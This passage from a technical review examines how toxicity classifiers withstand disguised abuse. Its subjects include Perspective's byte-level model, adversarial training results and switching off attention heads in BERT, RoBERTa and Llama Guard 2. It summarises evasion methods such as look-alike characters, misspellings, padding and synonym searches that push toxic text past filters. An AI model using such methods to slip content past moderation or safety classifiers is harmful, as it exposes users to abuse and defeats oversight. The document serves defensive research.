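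On unaltered comments, the byte-level model scored about the same as the older Perspective, the customized BERT and mT5-small, a subword model with 148 million parameters. The byte-level model had the highest AUC at every rate above zero, though all four models got worse as the rate rose.

The customized BERT is the most useful comparison because it trained on the same private comments, which presumably include many words that users disguised. It was also pretrained on about 4 billion sequences, compared with 128 million for the byte-level model. The byte-level model's lead therefore probably did not come from training on more disguised words. But the two networks differed in depth and training method, so the test can't show how much of the lead came from reading bytes.

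Lees and colleagues call the test synthetic and say they did not intend it to represent realistic attacks. It alters far more text than most people would. At a rate of 30 percent, a six-letter word has a 12 percent chance of staying intact, and at 50 percent the chance is under 2 percent. On the Portuguese sports forum, by contrast, most disguised swear words had only one kind of change. In one way the test is easier than a search attack, because the program never checks which replacements lower the score.

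The byte-level model also adapted better when Lees and colleagues trained it further on comments altered at the 30 percent rate. It reached an AUC of 0.860, which they describe as a full recovery. With the same training, mT5-small reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on unaltered comments. If a site can train its existing subword model on the alterations it expects, a gap of 0.015 may not justify replacing that model.

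### Accuracy on ordinary text

Most comments contain no disguised words, so a robust classifier is of limited use if it makes more mistakes on normal writing. The table compares the larger byte-level model with mT5-base, a subword model of nearly the same size, on text that was not deliberately altered for the test.

| Test | Measure | Byte-level | mT5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in 12 languages | AUC | 0.919 | 0.906 |
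| The English comments among them | AUC | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Contest comments in six languages | AUC | 0.937 | 0.924 |
| Tweets about women and immigrants | F1 | 0.551 | 0.577 |
| Veiled insults | AUC | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Hate expressed with emoji | accuracy | 0.908 | 0.868 |

The byte-level model was at least as accurate on every test except the tweets, though its pretraining on comments may partly explain this. Its biggest advantage was on emoji. Lees and colleagues suggest that the model can adapt how it groups bytes to handle emoji during further training, whereas a subword model's vocabulary stays fixed.

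For English alone, the customized BERT did slightly better than either, with an AUC of 0.982. A site that moderates only English and sees little disguised text might lose a little accuracy by switching to a model that reads bytes. Across all 12 languages, however, the customized BERT averaged only 0.840.

### The cost of longer sequences

A transformer takes more computation to process a text as bytes than as subwords, because the byte sequence is longer and the model compares every position with every other. If a subword covers four bytes on average, a 512-byte comment has 128 subwords and requires 128², or about 16,000, comparisons. Processing the same comment as bytes requires 512², or about 262,000. Jigsaw's model halves the length of the byte sequence, which reduces this to about 66,000, still four times as many as for subwords.

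Lees and colleagues measured how much their changes sped up training. A plain byte-level model completed 18.3 training steps per second. Grouping the bytes and shortening the sequence raised this to 26.5, and removing the part of the network that generates text, which a classifier doesn't need, raised it to 32.9. The larger model completed 15.0. They gave no comparable figures for mT5 or BERT, so it remains unclear how much slower training is on bytes than on subwords.

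The smaller model was fast enough for a busy service. In a load test, one TPU v2 chip handled 1,000 requests per second with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds. At that rate, six chips could handle Perspective's peak daily traffic if it were spread evenly over the day. Jigsaw chose the larger model for the public service, where the typical delay was about 200 milliseconds. Lees and colleagues expected the delay to fall as traffic grew, because batches of requests would fill faster.

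Some languages need more bytes per character than others. Jigsaw pretrained the model on sequences of up to 512 bytes, enough for about 512 characters of plain English but only about 170 characters of Hindi in its own script, where each character takes three bytes. A single model is still simpler for a multilingual service to run, because engineers have fewer models to maintain and no vocabulary file to match to each version.

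### Which languages used the new model

Jigsaw began using the larger model on December 9, 2021, for ten languages new to Perspective: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish stayed on the older models, although an appendix to the paper also lists Russian under the new one. To get the new model's score for English, developers had to request a separate, experimental rating.

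Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the byte-level model over time, but it is unclear when or whether Jigsaw moved English. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* later listed 18 languages, the original 17 plus Swedish. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes the byte-level model as one that Perspective uses but names no languages. German may have moved, since *Toxic Bias*, a study of Perspective's German scores, refers to Perspective's "multilingual model". The study found that a site would moderate four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

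English scores did change sharply at some point before February 2023. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from a language model whose developers had published its Perspective results only a few months earlier. The developers had taken the highest toxicity score among 25 outputs for each prompt and averaged those scores over all prompts. On the same text, that average fell from 0.332 to 0.236, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop. Either a switch to the byte-level model or ordinary retraining of the old one could have caused it.

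This uncertainty makes later attacks on Perspective harder to interpret. In a 2025 study, for example, Shen and colleagues fooled Perspective with misspellings about as often as they fooled a RoBERTa classifier. If Perspective had switched to a byte-level model for English by then, reading bytes gave it little protection against an attacker who could search for a working misspelling. Otherwise, the result is not evidence about byte-level models.

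## Training classifiers on altered text

A classifier that reads letters or bytes still has to learn that a "1" can stand for an "i". Adversarial training teaches this by adding perturbed texts to the training data with their original labels. The method works with any type of model and does not slow down the finished classifier.

### How the training works

A developer chooses some perturbations, such as swapped letters or look-alike characters, and applies them to copies of the training texts. The classifier then trains on both versions. Training minimizes the loss L, or prediction error. With altered copies included, the loss for each text becomes

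L(original text, label) + λ × L(altered text, label)

where λ sets how much the altered copy counts.

Keeping the toxic label on altered text makes sense only if the text is still abusive. In one attack from *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024), a language model chose the replacement words and changed one insult to "child" and another to "wolf". A classifier trained on these sentences as toxic would learn to treat "wolf" as a sign of abuse.

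The developer should test the retrained classifier on ordinary text, on the attacks used in training, and on attacks left out of training. The last test is the closest to real use, because people can invent new ways to disguise toxic text after training ends.

One-time augmentation uses the same altered texts throughout training, while repeated adversarial training makes new ones as the model changes, so the simulated attack adapts to each improvement. The fast gradient method (FGM) does this at every training step by calculating which small change to the numbers representing the words would raise the loss most, then training the model on the changed numbers. These rarely match any real word, so FGM prepares a model for misspellings only indirectly.

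### Training on disguised and padded comments

Kurita and colleagues used one-time augmentation against their own attack, which disguises toxic words and repeats harmless phrases. The table gives results on Wikipedia comments. In the last two columns, the number before each arrow is for a classifier trained on ordinary comments, and the number after is for one trained on altered comments. The precision figures are calculated from the published recall and F1.

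| Classifier | Recall, no attack | Recall under attack | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 → 0.632 | 0.69 → 0.51 |
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 → 0.643 | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 → 0.696 | 0.51 → 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 → 0.765 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.894 | 0.597 → 0.733 | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| BERT and autoencoder together | | 0.725 → 0.799 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

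Training on altered text recovered about half of the recall that BERT had lost. Part of the gain came from flagging more comments of every kind, since precision fell from 0.59 to 0.51. On tweets, the attack lowered BERT's score from 0.721 to 0.342, and training raised it to 0.446, recovering only about a quarter of the loss.

The conditions favored the defense because the same program altered the training and test comments using the same list of toxic words. Kurita and colleagues point out that a real attacker can easily change the list. They also doubt that every edit leaves a pattern a model can learn. In fastText, for example, swapping two letters changes each word's fragments differently.

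The logistic regression gained the most recall from adversarial training, but its recall was still the lowest. ELMo and BERT, which had performed best under the attack before training, still outperformed the logistic regression and fastText afterward. Kurita and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works well only if the model already represents altered words in a fairly stable way.

### Learning to guess the original word

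They therefore built a contextual denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover disguised words before it learns anything about toxicity. They trained it as follows:

1. A program took text from web pages and online comments, disguised 70 percent of the words and hid 10 percent.
2. A small network read the letters of each word and turned them into a vector.
3. A transformer combined each word's vector with those of the words around it.
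4. The network predicted the original word at every position, and training corrected its mistakes.

The network can use both the remaining letters and the words "You are an" to restore "You are an idoit". The toxicity classifier receives the network's internal vectors, joined to ordinary fastText vectors, rather than the restored sentence, so an uncertain guess doesn't commit the classifier to one wrong word.

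The program disguises all sorts of words, so the autoencoder depends on knowing the types of edit an attacker will make, but not which insults they will target. Kurita and colleagues consider predicting the edits a smaller problem, because only a limited range of edits leaves a word readable.

Before any adversarial training, the autoencoder caught more comments with disguised words than BERT did (recall of 0.642 against 0.608) but fewer padded comments (0.810 against 0.882). Because each model was better at detecting one kind of altered comment, the ensemble averages their scores.

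Without adversarial training, the ensemble had much higher recall (0.725) than either model alone, but its precision was about 0.10 lower, probably because it flagged text more readily. The result after adversarial training is better evidence that combining the models helps, because the ensemble's precision was about the same as BERT's and its recall was higher (0.799 versus 0.765). On the tweets, the adversarially trained ensemble's recall of 0.604 was well above BERT's 0.446, but its lead over the autoencoder's 0.596 amounted to only about two tweets.

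### Training on spellings from real users

Le and colleagues trained BERT on misspellings that people had written. Their attack, ANTHRO, draws on spellings from one collection of texts. For the defense, they searched a separate collection of 34 million news comments for misspellings and added one altered example to the training data for each ordinary one.

| Dataset | ANTHRO | ANTHRO with TextBugger |
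|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72% → 41% | 82% → 72% |
| Hate speech | 82% → 30% | 97% → about 70% |
| Cyberbullying | 71% → 35% | 88% → 67% |

The attack success rates before each arrow are for ordinary BERT, and those after it are for the retrained model. Retraining cut ANTHRO's success by about half or more but helped much less when the attacker could also use TextBugger's invented typos. The training examples probably contained few of these typos.

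Even the ANTHRO result isn't a clean test of unfamiliar spellings. The two collections had no texts in common, but both included online news comments, and people on different sites often misspell a word in the same way. Le and colleagues had earlier found over half of ANTHRO's variants of offensive words in a set of 34 million news comments. If those were the comments in the defender's collection, the defender had access to many of the attacker's spellings.

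### Training on attacks aimed at the classifier

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon trained their classifiers on altered texts that had already evaded detection. Their attack, ToxicTrap, tries misspellings, look-alike characters and synonyms until the classifier labels a toxic text harmless. Changing "The village idiot" to a ruder synonym lowered the toxicity score from 0.93 to less than 0.001. After adversarial training, the altered phrase scored 0.87.

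The classifier first learns from ordinary text, and attack programs then search for edits that fool it. Next, it trains on the originals and the successful edits together. The programs don't search again as the classifier improves, so the training is one-time augmentation. Bespalov and colleagues then ran a fresh attack on the finished model, which is a harder test than reusing old examples.

| Classifier | Success rate, no defense | Trained on ToxicTrap | Trained on five other attacks |
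|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99% | 60% | |
| Wikipedia comments, several labels | 99% | 72% | |
| Davidson tweets, three classes | 72% | 11% | 6% |

Most attacks on the Wikipedia comments still succeeded after training, but they took more queries. For the simpler classifier, the average rose from 48 to 104 per comment. Training may have helped less on comments than on tweets partly because comments tend to be longer, which gives the attacker more words to try.

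The 6 percent in the last column is weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks than it seems. The model was not trained on ToxicTrap itself, but the five training attacks included versions of DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, which together make almost every kind of edit that ToxicTrap makes. Three of the five also take their synonyms from the same set of word vectors as ToxicTrap. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that such shared patterns explain the result.

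Training on five attacks also lowered the average F1 over the three classes from 0.730 to 0.685 on ordinary tweets. Training on ToxicTrap alone left F1 practically unchanged on all three tasks.

### Protection against new kinds of attack

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) measured how well training on one kind of edit protects a classifier against other kinds. They randomly altered 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words in each text, with methods including shuffled letters, missing vowels, look-alike characters, inserted symbols and natural typos. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to RoBERTa's performance under attack, where 100 percent is its score on ordinary text. They measured toxic comment detection by AUC and the other task by accuracy.

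| Training examples | Toxic comments | Labeling parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of edit as in the test | 12 | 16 |
| Every kind except the one in the test | 9 | 4 |
| One different kind | 7 | 1 |

In toxicity classification, training on a mixture of edits other than the attack's own gave three quarters of the benefit of knowing the attack in advance. Far less of the benefit carried over in part-of-speech tagging, possibly because a toxicity classifier can use whatever clues remain in a comment, while a tagger must label every word. Training on altered text also raised AUC on unaltered comments, so part of the gain came from a generally better classifier. None of these attacks searched for edits that fooled the classifier, and the gain would probably have been smaller against attacks that did.

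Resistance to an unfamiliar attack also depends on how closely it resembles the attacks used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on only two attacks, one of which inserted characters. The filter trailed a model trained on every attack by at most 2.3 points on unfamiliar deletions, swaps, substitutions and extra spaces. Its protection was much weaker and less consistent against look-alike characters and control codes that reorder text on the screen.

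Eger and Benz found nearly the opposite for look-alikes. Training on all the other edits improved performance against look-alikes by 8 to 29 points, among the largest gains for toxic comments. Their training mixture was much more varied, and look-alikes had also done the most damage, so there was more lost performance to recover. Training on a narrow set of attacks therefore seems riskier than training on a broad one, even if the narrow set includes the most common disguises.

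Two other results give mixed support for training on simple disguises. Lee and colleagues found that a HateBERT model trained on Korean text with two kinds of change per sentence did better on more heavily disguised sentences than models trained on those heavier disguises. But when Górski and colleagues trained a Polish classifier on look-alike characters and leetspeak, many of its remaining errors involved those disguises.

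Disguises also change after a classifier is deployed. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, built a set of 38,000 comments with nine kinds of alteration and found that models trained on one kind performed poorly on others. Retraining on each new disguise can help, but it may make the model worse at detecting older ones. Their method therefore saves some earlier examples and penalizes large changes in the model's internal representation of them. A site's operators still have to notice a new disguise and label examples of it before they can retrain the model.

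Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that delay in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. A large language model rewrites each incoming comment in several ways, and the system averages the scores of the original and the rewrites. If a disguised insult scores 0.2 and four plain rewordings score 0.8, the average is 0.68. This method doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, but the model must recognize the disguised insult and preserve it in the rewrites. If the model softened "idoit" to "mistaken person", the rewrite would score lower, which would help the attacker.

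Their full system combines several classifiers, using a network to weight each one's score. They train the classifiers and the network alternately on simulated attacks, using separate data for each so that the weights reflect how the classifiers perform on unfamiliar text. This is closer to training against an adapting opponent than training on a fixed set of altered comments, as Kurita and colleagues did, but it requires several extra model runs for every comment.

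### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga studied which attention heads in a classifier an attack exploits. Attention heads are small components that set how much information each token takes from the other tokens. The BERT and RoBERTa models they used each have 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They used their white-box attack, which replaces words rather than misspelling them.

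1. On ordinary text, they set the output of one head to zero, measured how much the loss rose, and repeated this for every head. A large rise means that the classifier relies on that head.
2. They did the same on texts where the attack had succeeded. If the loss fell when a head was off, that head had been helping the attack.
3. They switched off the most harmful heads, without retraining, and measured accuracy again.

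The datasets were Jigsaw's online comments and ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3. Accuracy on attacked text starts near zero because that text includes only successful attacks. All figures are percentage points.

| Classifier and data | Lost on ordinary text without its most important head | Regained under attack, one head off | Regained under attack, five heads off |
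|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 5.0 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 11.6 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.6 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.5 | 23.5 | 38.9 |

On Jigsaw, the head that mattered most for ordinary comments also helped the attack most, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga call a bottleneck. On ToxiGen, many heads contributed, and the important ones were mostly different from the ones the attack exploited. To check that the choice of heads wasn't due to chance, Furniturewala and Zubiaga identified the heads using half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half. The results differed by less than one point.

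They then compared switching off two heads with FGM and with one-time augmentation. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary text, then on attacked text.

| Classifier and data | No defense | Two heads off | FGM | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0.0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0.0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
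| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0.0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

Switching off heads worked better on Jigsaw, while augmentation, which retrains the classifier on attacked text, worked better on ToxiGen. The proposed explanation is that the Jigsaw classifier has a bottleneck, relying mostly on one head, while the ToxiGen classifier relies on many. On this account, switching off a dominant head removes most of the vulnerability, whereas retraining disturbs the head that ordinary accuracy depends on. When the classifier relies on many heads, switching off one or two has little effect, but retraining can adjust all of them slightly.

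FGM was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked comments fell from 69.0 to 12.4 percent after one more pass through the training data, and the table reports only the best pass. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attribute this instability to the bottleneck, but didn't test that explanation directly.

### Does the Jigsaw result help against abuse?

The Jigsaw figures are much less encouraging for a site that wants to catch disguised abuse. At least 88 percent of the successful attacks on BERT and 76 percent of those on RoBERTa made the classifier flag harmless comments. A program that labeled every comment harmless would therefore do about as well on the attacked texts as the classifiers did with five attention heads turned off.

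Furniturewala and Zubiaga themselves describe the bottleneck heads as detectors of toxic text. When they switched off two heads in RoBERTa, accuracy on ordinary comments fell by 1.67 points if 10 percent of the comments were toxic, but by 36.88 points if 90 percent were. If t is the toxic share, then

loss of accuracy = t × (drop in recall) − (1 − t) × (gain on harmless comments)

Solving the formula for the two measurements gives a drop in recall of about 41 points and a gain of about 3 points on harmless comments. On the natural mix, where 7.9 percent of comments are toxic, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.7 points, close to the measured loss of 0.6 points.

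RoBERTa's accuracy was 79.9 percent on a test set in which half the comments were toxic and 94.5 percent on the natural mix, which implies that it originally caught about 63 percent of toxic comments. With the two heads off, it would catch only a little over 20 percent. Overall accuracy falls only slightly because toxic comments are rare. Switching off these heads would probably do more harm than good as a defense against evasion.

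The ToxiGen results are more relevant because about half of those texts are toxic and augmentation kept accuracy on ordinary text. However, all the defenses were tested on attacks made against the original classifier. An attacker with access to the repaired model could search for new edits that fool it.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also found that switching off one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads, in an early layer, regained 37.3 points on attacked ToxiGen texts. In the abstract, they report a loss of at most 0.6 points on ordinary text, apparently for this model as well, but in the limitations section they say they had not yet measured the loss for Llama Guard 2.

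### Unequal results across demographic groups

They also grouped the attacked texts by the group each one mentions and switched off the two most harmful attention heads. On Jigsaw, BERT regained 49.7 points on comments about Black people, 57.5 on those about white people and 90.0 on those about Hindus. It regained all 100 points on comments about people with intellectual or learning disabilities. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to over 40 for those about Native Americans.

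Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these gaps as unequal vulnerability, but the figures measure only how well one repair worked. On Jigsaw, the repair mostly restored harmless comments, so a group that appears more often in toxic comments would show a smaller gain for that reason alone. Comparing attack success rates on toxic comments about each group would measure vulnerability.

Some of the extreme values also come from very few texts. Several Jigsaw groups, including Hindus and people with intellectual disabilities, had fewer than 30 attacked comments. The ToxiGen groups averaged about 50 to 55 each, so gaps of ten points could easily be chance. The gap between 9.8 and 40 is harder to attribute to chance, and it means that an average can hide how little a defense does for some of the people it should protect.

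### False alarms on typos and dialect

Training can teach a classifier that unusual spelling is itself a sign of abuse. Suppose a training set has 1,000 toxic and 9,000 harmless comments, and a developer adds copies of only the toxic ones with digits in place of letters. Every comment written that way is toxic, so the model may learn to flag "gr8". If the developer alters the harmless comments too, only 10 percent of the altered copies are toxic, the same share as in the original data. Kang and colleagues altered both kinds for this reason, as Gröndahl and colleagues had in 2018, but Bespalov and colleagues attacked only toxic texts.

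Training on altered text can make a classifier flag more harmless comments even when the text is ordinary. After Kurita and colleagues trained BERT on altered comments, its F1 on unaltered ones fell from 0.685 to 0.653. Combined with their recall figures, this implies that the number of harmless comments flagged for every 100 toxic comments in the test set rose from about 75 to 86. If the test set has the same share of toxic comments as the whole dataset, the false alarm rate rose from about 7.9 to 9.1 percent.

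Augmentation harmed RoBERTa more in Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests. It misclassified 16.4 percent of ordinary Jigsaw comments afterward, compared with 5.6 percent before. Only 7.9 percent of the comments were toxic, so at least 8.5 percent of all comments were non-toxic ones that RoBERTa flagged as toxic. Yang and colleagues saw an even larger increase after tuning GPT-4o-mini on ten disguised examples. All the disguised texts in their collection are toxic, which would encourage the shortcut that Kang and colleagues tried to prevent.

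The evidence on ordinary typos is more reassuring. One of Eger and Benz's attacks inserts mistakes that people made while editing Wikipedia. Training RoBERTa on all the other kinds of edit raised its AUC on comments with these mistakes by about 4 to 7 points at the two lower attack levels. The model became better at telling misspelled abuse from misspelled harmless text, though a site would still have to check that its threshold doesn't now flag more of the harmless comments.

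None of these experiments tested dialect separately. Unlike most typos, dialect spellings recur throughout a person's writing, so a classifier that associates them with toxicity could repeatedly flag the same people. Altering standard English comments at random doesn't reproduce that pattern. A site would need to include harmless comments by people who write in the dialect in its training data, and use a separate set of such comments to measure false alarms before and after retraining.
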